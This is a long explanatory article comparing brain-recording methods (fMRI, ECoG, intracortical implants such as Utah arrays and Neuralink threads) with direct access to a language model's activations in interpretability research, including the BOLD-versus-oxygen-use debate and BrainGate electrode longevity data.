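# Brain scans, brain implants and AI interpretability: what limited access to brains teaches about reading neural networks

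## What brain scans, brain implants and model activations record

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does from the numbers inside it. Its researchers, and the journalists who report on them, often compare the work to scanning a brain. Neuroscientists also try to explain behaviour from the inside, but their instruments either blur the activity of a living human brain or record only a tiny part of it. Researchers who have an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes, can record every value the model produces.

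### Biological and artificial neurons

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Input arrives at its dendrites, which are branching fibres, and changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a longer fibre called the axon. At the synapse, where the axon meets the next neuron, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push that neuron's voltage up or down. After each spike, the neuron cannot fire again for a short time called the refractory period. *A Novel Robotic Controller Using Neural Engineering Framework-Based Spiking Neural Networks* gives the usual count for the human nervous system, around 86 billion neurons. Rana, Babushkina and colleagues (2025), in *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, put it at more than 100 billion, each connected to thousands of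 others.

Spikes are all-or-nothing, so stronger input can make a neuron fire more often but does not make each spike bigger. Spikes and the events at synapses take milliseconds. Other chemical signals in the brain rise and fall over minutes or hours, as Rana and colleagues point out, and synapses themselves grow stronger or weaker with experience. Even a record of every spike would therefore leave out part of what goes on in a brain.

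An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic with a loose resemblance to the cell. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the neuron's activation. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the constant is zero, the sum is 0.7. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.7. If training had set the first weight to −0.5, the sum would be −1.3 and the activation would be zero.

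A weight corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse, with positive weights for excitation and negative ones for inhibition. But an artificial neuron has no pulse, refractory period or chemistry, and its output is a number that a computer calculates and can store. Researchers also use "activation" more broadly, for any number or list of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output.

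### How a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes step by step.

First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each identifier with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned during training.

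These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first contain information about both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can remove the information about the animal. The second part, a feed-forward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains artificial neurons of the kind described above and works on each token's vector separately.

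Neither part replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it. Leaving out a rescaling step, a token's vector x changes within one layer as follows:

x′ = x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The result x″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the terms of the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of technical articles from the AI company Anthropic, each part "reads" from the stream by taking weighted combinations of its numbers and "writes" to it by addition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the stream as a communication channel that all the parts share. This makes a model much easier to record, because whatever one layer passes to a later layer has to go through the stream. In a brain, the corresponding signals travel along billions of separate axons.

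After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's score. With only three candidates, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A language model's computation therefore has natural time steps, from layer to layer for each token and from token to token through the text.

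A model's weights come from training rather than from engineers' choices. Training starts with random values, gives the model a snippet of text, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct next word more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), training repeats this process trillions of times, and a model has billions or even trillions of weights and similar learned values. The people who build a model therefore know very little about what the learned numbers accomplish, even though they know all of its arithmetic.

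### The instruments

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. It works because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. The scanner gives one value at a time for each voxel, a small block of tissue. The resulting BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal is an indirect and delayed measure of neural activity. It peaks three to six seconds after the activity begins, according to *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026).

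Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a strip or grid of electrodes that a surgeon places on the surface of the brain. Jain and colleagues estimate that it picks up the combined electrical activity of about 500,000 surrounding neurons. Intracortical electrodes go into the brain tissue, where a fine tip close to a neuron can detect that neuron's individual spikes. One of the most widely used intracortical implants has 96 electrodes.

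A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech. A sensor acquires a signal, software extracts a pattern from it, and the pattern controls an output such as a cursor or a robotic arm. The user sees the result and can adjust. The sensor can be any of the instruments above or electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), so the term "BCI" does not imply any particular recording quality.

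Recording a language model's activations requires no sensor. The computer must calculate them all to produce the next token, and the researcher has the program save the values it would otherwise discard.

### The comparison in public writing

Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, called a new research tool "a bit like the fMRI scans neuroscientists use". Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* compares the company's methods to MRI and EEG. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI". A writer for the news site Futurism wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal steps, "resembles how doctors use MRIs to study brain activity". That wording is loose, since an ordinary MRI shows anatomy and only functional MRI tracks activity.

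The popular comparison has a more serious mismatch in the case that Kahn reported, where it pairs a tool for recording with a tool for interpreting recordings. An fMRI scanner produces a record that nobody would otherwise have, which a neuroscientist must then interpret. Anthropic's researchers already had their model's raw activations but needed a way to make sense of them. They trained a second model, a "cross-layer transcoder", to re-express the first model's computations in pieces that people could recognise, such as all the conjugations of one verb.

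### Resolution, coverage and access

Resolution, coverage and access are easy to confuse. Resolution is the smallest region and the shortest time that a measurement can distinguish, and an instrument may resolve small regions but not short times, or the reverse. Coverage is the share of a system's parts that the instrument records. Access is what an investigator can do with the system: record it, repeat a run, change its parts and inspect its wiring.

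*Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a long Wait But Why essay for general readers, illustrates the difference between coverage, resolution in space and resolution in time by comparing the brain to a baseball stadium. The neurons are the spectators, and the instruments are microphones. Microphones against the outer wall pick up the whole crowd, so a listener can tell to the second when it cheers but cannot make out a single voice. Scalp EEG is roughly like this, with high coverage, good resolution in time and very poor resolution in space. A microphone on one spectator's collar picks up every word that person says but doesn't show whether the rest of the stadium agrees. Its resolution is excellent in both space and time, but its coverage is close to nil.

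fMRI is less like the microphones than like a running count of drinks sold in each block of seats. The count covers the whole stadium and shows roughly where the excitement was, some time after it happened.

A researcher can have good recordings without being able to experiment, and vice versa. Suppose every spectator in a stadium wore a microphone. The listener would have the best possible resolution and coverage, but would still lack the access needed to replay the ninth inning with one spectator missing and find out whether he started the chant. Someone with microphones only outside the stadium might control its loudspeakers, and could learn a good deal by playing an announcement and noting how the roar changed.

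In recordings of human brains, coverage and detail trade off for practical reasons. *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* explains that electrodes inside the skull record more detail in space and time but miss much of the brain, because safety limits how many a surgeon may implant. fMRI and related methods cover the whole brain, but their resolution in time is on the order of seconds, according to *The time-evolving epileptic brain network*.

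| Record | What it picks up | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen | One to a few millimetres | Seconds | Whole brain |
| ECoG | Combined electrical activity of many neurons | Millimetres to about a centimetre | Milliseconds | Tissue near the electrodes |
| Intracortical electrodes | Spikes | Single neurons | Milliseconds | Neurons near the tips |
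| Model activations | The computed numbers themselves | Single artificial neurons | Each layer at each token | Whole network |

Whether resolution counts as "high" or "low" depends on the comparison. Jain and colleagues rate the spatial resolution of ECoG as high, and Wait But Why rates it as low. Both ratings are defensible, because electrodes on the cortex localise activity much better than electrodes on the scalp but much worse than a needle electrode beside a single cell.

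Access to a model also depends on who is examining it. A member of the public who uses a commercial chatbot sees only their own messages and the model's replies. The company's staff can record any activation in the same model, overwrite it and run the prompt again.

### Weak instruments or hard explanations

On one view, minds are opaque because measurements of them are limited, and neuroscientists would understand them if they could record every neuron and repeat every experiment. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, was similarly confident about language models. He told Kahn in March 2025 that within a year or two people would know more about how models think than about how humans do, because "we can just do all the experiments we want."

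The other account holds that a recording, however good, is only the beginning. Quanta Magazine compares the data available on a language model to a perfect map of a person's brain plus an electrode for each neuron, but notes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." Anthropic's information sheet likewise acknowledges that when looking inside a model, "we don't immediately understand what we're seeing". The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what the two fields borrow from each other, argues that the standard tools of neuroscience can fail to explain even modestly complex circuits. If so, sharper recordings of the brain would not be enough to make those tools work.

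Keller and Eisenmann locate the gap using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. In 1982, Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Engineers understand a language model's machinery well enough to write down every matrix multiplication, and they set the training objective themselves. They still cannot predict from this which abilities a model will have. They are missing the procedure that training has left in the weights, which no instrument displays directly.

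Both fields want transparency, which is distinct from recording. It is the degree to which an investigator can explain and predict what a system does from its internal workings. A developer can record everything that happens inside a language model, but how transparent the model is remains an open question. Language models are therefore a useful test, because incomplete recording cannot explain whatever remains obscure about them.

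The test is limited as evidence about people. A brain differs from a transformer in many ways, and it might be easier or harder to explain if anyone could record all of it. Poor measurement also does not always prevent successful prediction, since brain-computer interfaces extract usable commands from very partial recordings. Calling a language model a "mind" is more a convenience than a claim about it. With those reservations, we can ask of both systems how much of the difficulty in understanding a mind comes from bad measurement, and how much would remain if the measurements were perfect.

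## What one fMRI measurement averages over

Each fMRI value averages over a great many neurons and several seconds, and it also depends on things other than neural activity.

### From neural activity to a voxel value

Neurons use energy to send and receive signals, and the brain stores very little, so blood has to deliver oxygen continuously. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they take more oxygen from the blood nearby. This leaves more deoxyhaemoglobin (haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen). Small vessels then widen and fresh blood flows in. Neuroscientists call this link between activity and blood flow neurovascular coupling.

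The extra flow normally delivers more oxygen than the neurons need. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during arithmetic and during an easier control task. In the regions where arithmetic raised the BOLD signal, blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by only 3.1%. Deoxyhaemoglobin therefore became scarcer there, even though the neurons were using more oxygen.

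Deoxyhaemoglobin disturbs the magnetic field around it, so the radio signal from the surrounding tissue fades faster. When fresh blood washes it out, the signal lasts longer and the voxel looks brighter. The change is small, averaging 0.37% in the regions that Epp and colleagues examined. A voxel's brightness means little on its own, so researchers compare two conditions and report the difference.

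Neurons use energy to receive signals as well as to fire, so "neural activity" can mean either. *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2008) reviews experiments that recorded electrical activity and fMRI together in the visual cortex of monkeys. The BOLD signal followed spikes less closely than it followed the slow voltage changes that reflect a region's inputs and local processing. In some cases, the BOLD response continued at full strength after the neurons had stopped spiking. A bright voxel is therefore better evidence that a region is receiving and processing signals than that it is sending them.

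Inhibition makes the signal harder to interpret because it also uses energy. Logothetis describes an experiment on a part of the cat's hearing pathway that receives excitation from one ear and inhibition from the other. Researchers deafened one ear and played a tone to the other, so the structure on one side of the brain received only inhibition. Its energy use went up. In the cortex, excitation and inhibition often increase together, which can raise a voxel's signal while its neurons' output barely changes. In other experiments, inhibition lowered the signal. A researcher who sees only the voxel's value cannot tell which of these happened.

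### Delay, blur and noise

The standard analysis of fMRI data allows for the BOLD signal's delay. The haemodynamic response function describes the change in signal that follows one brief burst of neural activity. According to Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz (2022), in *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, the human response typically peaks five to six seconds after the burst and is about three seconds wide, though both figures vary. The usual model treats the measured signal as neural activity convolved with this response, plus noise:

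y(t) = Σₖ h(k) · x(t − k) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the voxel's value at time t, x(t − k) is the neural activity in the voxel k seconds earlier, and ε(t) is noise. The weight h(k) is the haemodynamic response function, which sets how much activity from k seconds ago contributes to the signal now. Convolution means multiplying past activity by these weights and adding up the results.

Suppose, for simplicity, that h is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at delays of three to seven seconds, and zero otherwise. A single burst of size 1 then produces those values, with a peak after five seconds. Two such bursts one second apart produce 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is a single hump. One burst of double strength produces 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Noise can easily hide the small difference between the last two series. Bursts ten seconds apart would produce two separate humps.

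The delay by itself does little harm, since a researcher can shift the whole record back by five seconds. The width of the response is a bigger problem because it mixes activity from different moments. Researchers can leave long gaps between stimuli so that the responses don't overlap. This works for events they control, such as the appearance of a picture, but they can't put ten-second gaps between the steps by which a person recognises the picture.

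Noise comes partly from the scanner and partly from the body. Breathing, heartbeat, head movements and slow changes in the blood vessels all alter the signal. With task effects of well under 1%, researchers usually have to repeat a condition many times and average the results. If the noise is independent between repetitions, averaging four of them halves it and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce the blur, however, because h is the same in every repetition.

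The formula also assumes that responses add up and that h is the same whatever caused the activity. A mouse study in *Nature* gives reason to doubt the second assumption. It proposes that blood flow reflects the interplay of two groups of brain cells (Simons Foundation, *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain*, 2026). Landemard, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that the blood signal "reflects more than just bulk firing rate". If so, the same total firing could produce different blood responses, depending on which neurons fired.

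### How many neurons share one value

The number of neurons in a voxel can be estimated by multiplying its volume by the density of neurons in the tissue. Logothetis's 2008 review gives 5.5 million neurons for a voxel of 55 cubic millimetres (the volume of a cube with sides of about 3.8 mm), or 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, a 2 mm cube (8 cubic millimetres) would hold about 800,000 neurons, and a 0.8 mm cube (0.512 cubic millimetres) would hold about 51,000.

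Other sources give much lower densities. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* puts the average for the human cerebral cortex at 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, a study of eye movements in monkeys, uses a figure equivalent to about 16,000.

| Source of the density | Neurons per mm³ | In a 3 mm cube | In a 2 mm cube | In a 0.8 mm cube |
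|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logothetis | 100,000 | 2.7 million | 800,000 | 51,000 |
| *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* | 40,000 | 1.1 million | 320,000 | 20,000 |
| *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* | 16,000 | 430,000 | 130,000 | 8,000 |

Neuron density varies between species, brain regions and layers of cortex, so no single figure is right everywhere. One direct count suggests that 100,000 is too high for at least some human tissue. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* reports that researchers found roughly 57,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and 150 million synapses in about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Many voxels also contain fewer neurons than the table suggests because they include some white matter, fluid or a large vein. Still, even at the lowest estimate, each value from a very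 fine scan averages over thousands of neurons, and each value from an ordinary scan averages over more than 100,000.

An average can hide neurons that behave in opposite ways. If half the neurons in a voxel respond only to red and the other half only to green, the voxel may respond equally to both and appear insensitive to colour. Researchers can partly get around this with fMRI adaptation, in which they repeat a stimulus until the response weakens, then change one property of it. If the signal rebounds, some neurons in the voxel are presumably sensitive to that property, even though others are not. But Logothetis warns that the adaptation may have occurred in an earlier region that feeds the one under study.

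### Limits of the scanner and limits of the blood vessels

Better scanners can make voxels smaller. Meyer-Baese and colleagues give typical voxel sizes of 3 to 4 mm at magnetic field strengths of 1.5 to 3 tesla, and 0.4 to 0.5 mm at 7 tesla and above. But smaller voxels help only if the blood in each voxel responds to the neurons in that same voxel. *Mesoscale Brain Mapping* (Marchant, Ferris and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether the accuracy of fMRI is now limited by voxel size or by how locally the blood responds.

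Veins are the clearest example of a limit set by the body. Blood leaves the active tissue and drains towards large veins on the surface of the cortex, carrying the change in oxygen with it, so the brightest voxel may be some distance from the neurons responsible. Marchant and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jonathan Polimeni's group showed people a pattern designed to produce activity in the shape of a letter M in the primary visual cortex. At 7 tesla and with 1 mm voxels, signals from the surface veins blurred the letter. When the researchers used only voxels from deep in the cortex, the M became visible and they located the activity about 40% more precisely. However, this made the measurement less sensitive, because the deep voxels responded only about half as strongly as those at the surface.

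Blood flow in the brain seems to be controlled more finely than researchers once thought. Newer work reviewed by Marchant and colleagues indicates that vessels less than 0.03 mm across help regulate it. Researchers used to put the limit of control at 2 to 5 mm because they assumed that muscles around fairly large arteries did the regulating. In *Cortical layer-specific differences in stimulus selectivity revealed with high-field fMRI*, Cho, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether fMRI can detect such fine detail. They injected anaesthetised cats with an iron-based contrast agent and scanned their visual cortex at 9.4 tesla with 0.25 mm voxels. In other cats, they used microscopes to watch single blood vessels. Both methods showed that layer 4 of the cortex was less selective for the orientation of a striped pattern than layers 2 and 3. Neurons in those layers differ in the same way, so blood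 responses can preserve differences between layers less than a millimetre apart.

The cats were anaesthetised and paralysed, and the researchers repeated each stimulus 22 to 26 times. Noise makes scanning people harder. Shrinking a voxel from 2 mm to 0.8 mm per side cuts its volume, and so roughly its signal, by a factor of 15.6. The number of measurements needed to make up for this loss by averaging grows with the square of that factor, so if the noise stayed the same, it would take about 244 times as many. In practice it takes fewer, because stronger magnets increase the signal and some of the noise shrinks along with the voxel.

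In *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T*, Zamboni, Watson and colleagues (2025) looked for small patches of V4, a visual area, that respond more strongly to curved lines than to straight ones. They used layer fMRI, which tries to separate activity at different depths of the cortex, with a 3-tesla magnet rather than a 7-tesla one. They measured changes in blood volume, which are less sensitive than BOLD to the large surface veins. Their 1.2 mm voxels covered only a slab of the visual cortex, and they averaged four runs of about 17 minutes for each of the five participants to reduce noise. The maps showed alternating patches that responded more strongly to curved or to straight lines, and the pattern was clearer in blood volume than in BOLD. Similar patches in macaques are only about 0.5 mm across, so if human ones are as small, voxels of this size would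 blur them together.

Blood vessels clearly limit fMRI's temporal resolution more than the scanner does. For part of the same study, Zamboni and colleagues took one BOLD image per second, but the blood response takes several times that long to peak. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, argues that more powerful scanners are unlikely to remove the method's main limitations, because "the limitations have neural origins." However small the voxels became, the signal would still mix excitation with inhibition, and input from the senses with feedback from other regions.

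### When BOLD and oxygen use disagree

Researchers usually interpret a rising BOLD signal as more neural activity and a falling one as less, which depends on blood flow changing by more than oxygen use does. If flow rises too little, deoxyhaemoglobin builds up and a voxel's signal falls even though its neurons are more active. In a standard model of the BOLD signal, a 23% rise in oxygen use with only about a 5% rise in flow would lower the signal by 1.3% (Epp et al.).

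They then looked for such cases in people. Besides ordinary BOLD scans, they measured blood flow, blood volume and the magnetic effects of deoxyhaemoglobin. From these they estimated the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracted from the blood. They multiplied that fraction by the blood flow and by the oxygen content of arterial blood to get the rate of oxygen use in each voxel. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction.

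In some voxels, mostly in the default mode network (a set of regions that usually become less active during demanding tasks), the BOLD signal rose when people recalled their own past and fell when they did arithmetic. During recall, the signal rose by 0.32%, blood flow by 5.9% and oxygen use by 3.5%, as the usual reading predicts. During arithmetic, the signal fell by 0.29% and blood flow by about 0.5%, but oxygen use still rose by 1.7%. Since both tasks were measured in the same voxels, differences in anatomy cannot explain why only the recall result fitted the usual reading.

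TUM, the researchers' university, announced the result in *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025) with the line "40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity". That is too strong, because the figure applies to voxels with significant changes in particular tasks, and the comparison is with an estimate of oxygen use, which is itself an indirect measure of neural activity.

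The 40% figure also faces a serious statistical objection. The figure comes from comparing the direction of two group averages in each voxel, without testing whether the average change in oxygen use was distinguishable from zero. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026) reanalysed data from 38 of the 40 participants and found no reliable change in oxygen use in 77.2% of the voxels. BOLD and oxygen use reliably agreed in 17.4% and reliably disagreed in 5.4%. The article also cites a simulation in which adding realistic noise to two perfectly matched measures made about 40% of voxels appear to disagree.

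The reanalysis has its own weaknesses. A reviewer of *Opposing BOLD signals* for the journal eLife pointed out that a non-significant result doesn't show that oxygen use stayed the same, or that it changed in the expected direction. Another reviewer asked whether differences in how the reanalysis selected voxels and calculated oxygen use could explain part of the gap.

The two analyses have more in common than their main conclusions suggest. Where the BOLD signal rose, the reanalysis found that it reliably agreed with oxygen use in 26% of voxels and reliably disagreed in only 0.4%. Epp and colleagues likewise found that regions with a rising BOLD signal used more oxygen overall. Where the signal fell, the reanalysis found disagreement in 14.6% of voxels and agreement in only 1.7%. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) found a similar mismatch during a demanding task, when use of glucose, the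 brain's main fuel, increased in several regions where the BOLD signal stayed flat or fell. A rising BOLD signal is therefore fairly good evidence that tissue is using more energy, but a falling one is poor evidence that it is using less.

### An imaginary fMRI scan of a language model

Suppose researchers could study a language model only with an instrument that had the limits of fMRI. The model has 100 layers of 50,000 artificial neurons each, 5 million in total, and writes 50 tokens a second.

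The model has no blood, so the instrument has to measure something else. Energy use would be a poor choice because a standard transformer does the same multiplications in a layer whether the activations come out large or small, so every layer would give about the same reading all the time. We'll assume the instrument measures the average size of the activations, ignoring their sign.

If each voxel held 800,000 neurons, as a 2 mm cube does at Logothetis's density, one value would cover 16 layers, and six or seven values would cover the whole model. If each held 51,000, as a 0.8 mm cube does, one value would cover roughly one layer. At 50 tokens a second, a blood response three seconds wide would spread over 150 tokens. Five seconds is a convenient round figure that allows for the tails of the response and the time needed to take an image, and it spans 250 tokens, or nearly 200 English words.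 Each value from the larger voxels would then average 800,000 × 250 = 200 million activations.

Researchers could still learn some things from these measurements. They could have the model write recipes for 30 seconds, then computer code for 30 seconds, and repeat the pair until the noise averaged out. With the smaller voxels, they could see which layers are more active for code than for recipes. They could also train a decoder on the 100 values to guess which kind of text the model was writing, much as researchers have used fMRI to recover the gist of stories that people hear.

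What the model did at any particular word would vanish. Suppose that a typical activation has size 1 and that some concept raises 100 neurons in one layer from 1 to 2. If this lasts for a single token, a one-layer voxel that averages over 250 tokens changes by

100 / (50,000 × 250) = 0.000008, or 0.0008%

The BOLD change that Epp and colleagues measured during arithmetic was over 400 times larger. If the concept stayed active for the entire 30 seconds, the change would be 100 / 50,000, or 0.2%, which is in the range that fMRI studies detect. But the value would not identify the concept, because any other concept that raised the activity of a different 100 neurons in the same layer by the same amount would produce the same reading. If one concept faded as the other appeared, the reading would not change.

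Similarly, Logothetis argues in the 2012 article that when a small number of neurons in a brain region carry out a function, broad changes in arousal or attention may dominate the blood response and make it impossible to tell what the region contributes to a task.

Slowing the model to one token every 20 seconds would separate the words in time. Researchers would then see each layer's average activity for each word, but still not which neurons were active. They also couldn't use adaptation to learn more about the neurons behind that average, because artificial neurons don't become less responsive from run to run. The same input and weights produce the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

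Losing this detail matters less for some questions. Logothetis doubts that single neurons are the right level for studying how the brain's large subsystems interact, even if someone could record them all, and suggests that voxels a little under 1 mm across might suit most questions. Similarly, a map of the most active layers could be the best summary of how a model divides up its work. But a researcher with the model's full activations can calculate that map in seconds and still examine any neuron at any word, which is impossible with the map alone.

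## How much of the brain implanted electrodes cover

Electrodes inside the cortex avoid most of the averaging that limits fMRI. But each one detects only neurons within a fraction of a millimetre of its tip, so even a large implant misses nearly all of the brain.

### How an electrode picks up spikes

When a neuron fires, positive ions rush into the cell, and an electrode tip in the fluid just outside registers a dip in voltage that lasts about a millisecond. The dip is roughly a thousand times smaller than the voltage change inside the cell, and it shrinks quickly with distance. Work in rodents suggests that an electrode can detect a neuron firing up to about 0.14 mm away, but that researchers can reliably tell which neuron fired only within about 0.05 mm.

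A sphere around the electrode tip has a volume of about 0.0005 cubic millimetres if its radius is the shorter distance, and 0.0115 if it is the longer one. At 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the middle estimate in the previous section, the smaller sphere holds about 21 neurons and the larger one about 460. But an electrode in human cortex usually picks up spikes from a few neurons at most, and often from none. Some neurons near the tip are too small to detect, some hardly ever fire, and inserting the electrode may have damaged others.

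Researchers assign spikes to neurons through spike sorting. Software filters out slow voltage changes, marks every dip that passes a threshold, and cuts out a snippet of a millisecond or two around each one. Spikes from the same neuron have similar shapes, while neurons at different distances or angles from the electrode produce different ones, so the snippets form clusters. Each cluster is a candidate neuron. Because of the refractory period, a neuron rarely fires twice within about two milliseconds, so a cluster with many spikes closer together than that probably mixes several neurons. If recording sites are close together, several of them pick up the same spike at different heights, which helps locate its source.

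Spike sorting makes mistakes, especially when two neurons produce similar shapes or when the electrode shifts slightly in the tissue. Many brain-computer interfaces therefore skip it and count all the dips at each electrode, whichever neurons they come from. Others measure spike-band power, the strength of the signal in the range of frequencies where spikes occur, which includes spikes too small to pass the threshold. The number of working electrodes can therefore differ from the number of neurons recorded.

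### Electrodes in use in 2026

The Utah array is a silicon chip about 4 mm wide with a grid of needle-shaped electrodes. The standard version has 96 electrodes, each 1 to 1.5 mm long. Surgeons can implant several arrays, and one recent speech implant used four smaller ones with 256 electrodes in total. Most recordings come from research sessions, though Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) describes long-term, independent use by a person with severe paralysis.

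ECoG grids for epilepsy patients usually have dozens of contacts about a centimetre apart, and research teams have used denser ones with about 250. The US company Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 contacts, which US regulators cleared in 2025 for up to 30 days of use. The contacts on such a film don't normally separate individual neurons, so it has lower resolution than an intracortical implant with the same number of channels.

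Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, uses a robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes into the cortex. Its first human implant had 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to IoT World Today's *Musk Neuralink Reports Issue With First Implanted Brain Chip*. Aigazine, a technology news site, reports that a newer version spreads the same number over 128 thinner threads. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 the company received permission for a larger trial of the device, which is still experimental, and put its total at more than 30 participants.

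An implant can have far fewer working channels than its specification sheet lists. Neuralink's first participant said that about 85% of the threads had come out of place, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Musk later said that 10–15% of that participant's electrodes were working, and the second participant's implant had about 400 working electrodes, or 39% (Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). After the first implant lost threads, Neuralink made its recording software more sensitive, and the participant kept using the implant to control a computer.

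Connexus, from the US company Paradromics, has just over 400 stiff platinum-iridium microwires on each module. Surgeons briefly placed a module in a person during epilepsy surgery in 2025, and the company has since set up a clinical study of longer use. Paradromics (2026) reports more than four years of stable recordings from similar electrodes and no movement of the arrays, but this evidence is the manufacturer's own and covers two sheep.

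Neuropixels probes put many more recording sites around the same neurons. The first version is a silicon needle up to a centimetre long with 960 sites, of which 384 can record at once. In people, researchers have mainly used these probes for a few minutes at a time during brain surgery. Leonard and colleagues (2024) recorded a total of 685 neurons this way, from nine brain locations across different operations.

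| Device | Recording channels | Placement | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array | 96 on the standard array | 1–1.5 mm into the cortex | Years |
| ECoG grid | Dozens to 1,024 | Surface of the cortex | Days or weeks in most patients, years in some BCI users |
| Neuralink threads | 1,024 | A few millimetres into the cortex | More than 30 participants |
| Connexus | Just over 400 per module | About 1.5 mm into the cortex | A brief recording in 2025, then a clinical study |
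| Neuropixels | 384 at a time | Up to about a centimetre deep | Mostly minutes, during surgery |

More electrodes generally mean more hardware in the brain, and nobody yet has good figures on the long-term risk. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are small, some count the same participants, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. It does not treat any of the designs as generally safe.

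### Twenty years of BrainGate recordings

BrainGate is the longest-running clinical trial programme for implanted brain-computer interfaces. Most earlier reports on how long electrode arrays last in humans covered only one or two people. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, a July 2025 preprint by Hahn, Stein and colleagues, pools data from BrainGate's first 14 participants, who enrolled between 2004 and 2019. Each had one or two 96-electrode Utah arrays, with 20 arrays in all.

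The researchers took one recording of at least five minutes from each of 2,319 sessions. They set a threshold for spikes at 4.5 times the typical size of each electrode's voltage fluctuations, and counted an electrode as working if it picked up at least two spikes per second. On average, 35.6% of electrodes worked, or about 34 per array. The share fell from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three.

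Arrays varied widely around this average. Some improved over time, many declined slowly, and three lost much of their signal within a year. One of those losses coincided with a participant accidentally knocking the connector on her head against her headboard. Another array worked poorly from the start, probably because tension on its wires had pulled its tips towards the surface of the brain. Electrodes also wear out. Electron microscopy of arrays from three other people showed damage to the metal tips after about 2.6 to 5.8 years in the brain.

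Hahn and colleagues then tested whether the signals still contained useful information about movement. They had suitable data for nine participants with 14 arrays, recorded while the person steered a cursor towards a target. For each attempt, a linear decoder turned 300 milliseconds of activity into an arrow that ideally pointed at the target. The researchers split the arrow into a part that pointed the right way and an error, then divided the size of the first by the size of the second to get what they call the decoding signal-to-noise ratio, or dSNR.

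A dSNR of 1 means the error is as large as the signal. If the error were entirely sideways, the arrow would be 45 degrees off target. Nine people without paralysis who used an ordinary mouse averaged 6.29, which would correspond to about 9 degrees. A typical array reached about a third of the mouse value, which would correspond to roughly 25 degrees. Three arrays peaked above 4.5. Eleven of the 14 arrays stayed useful throughout, with a dSNR generally above 1, and the average rose by 0.34 over the recording period even as electrodes failed.

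Decoding held up better than one would expect from the number of working electrodes. One participant's array detected few clear spikes but still gave good results from spike-band power. The relation between neural activity and intended movement was also fairly stable. For eight of the 11 useful arrays, tuning patterns measured less than a month apart had correlations above 0.6. A decoder trained on one day can therefore often work on another without the user recalibrating it.

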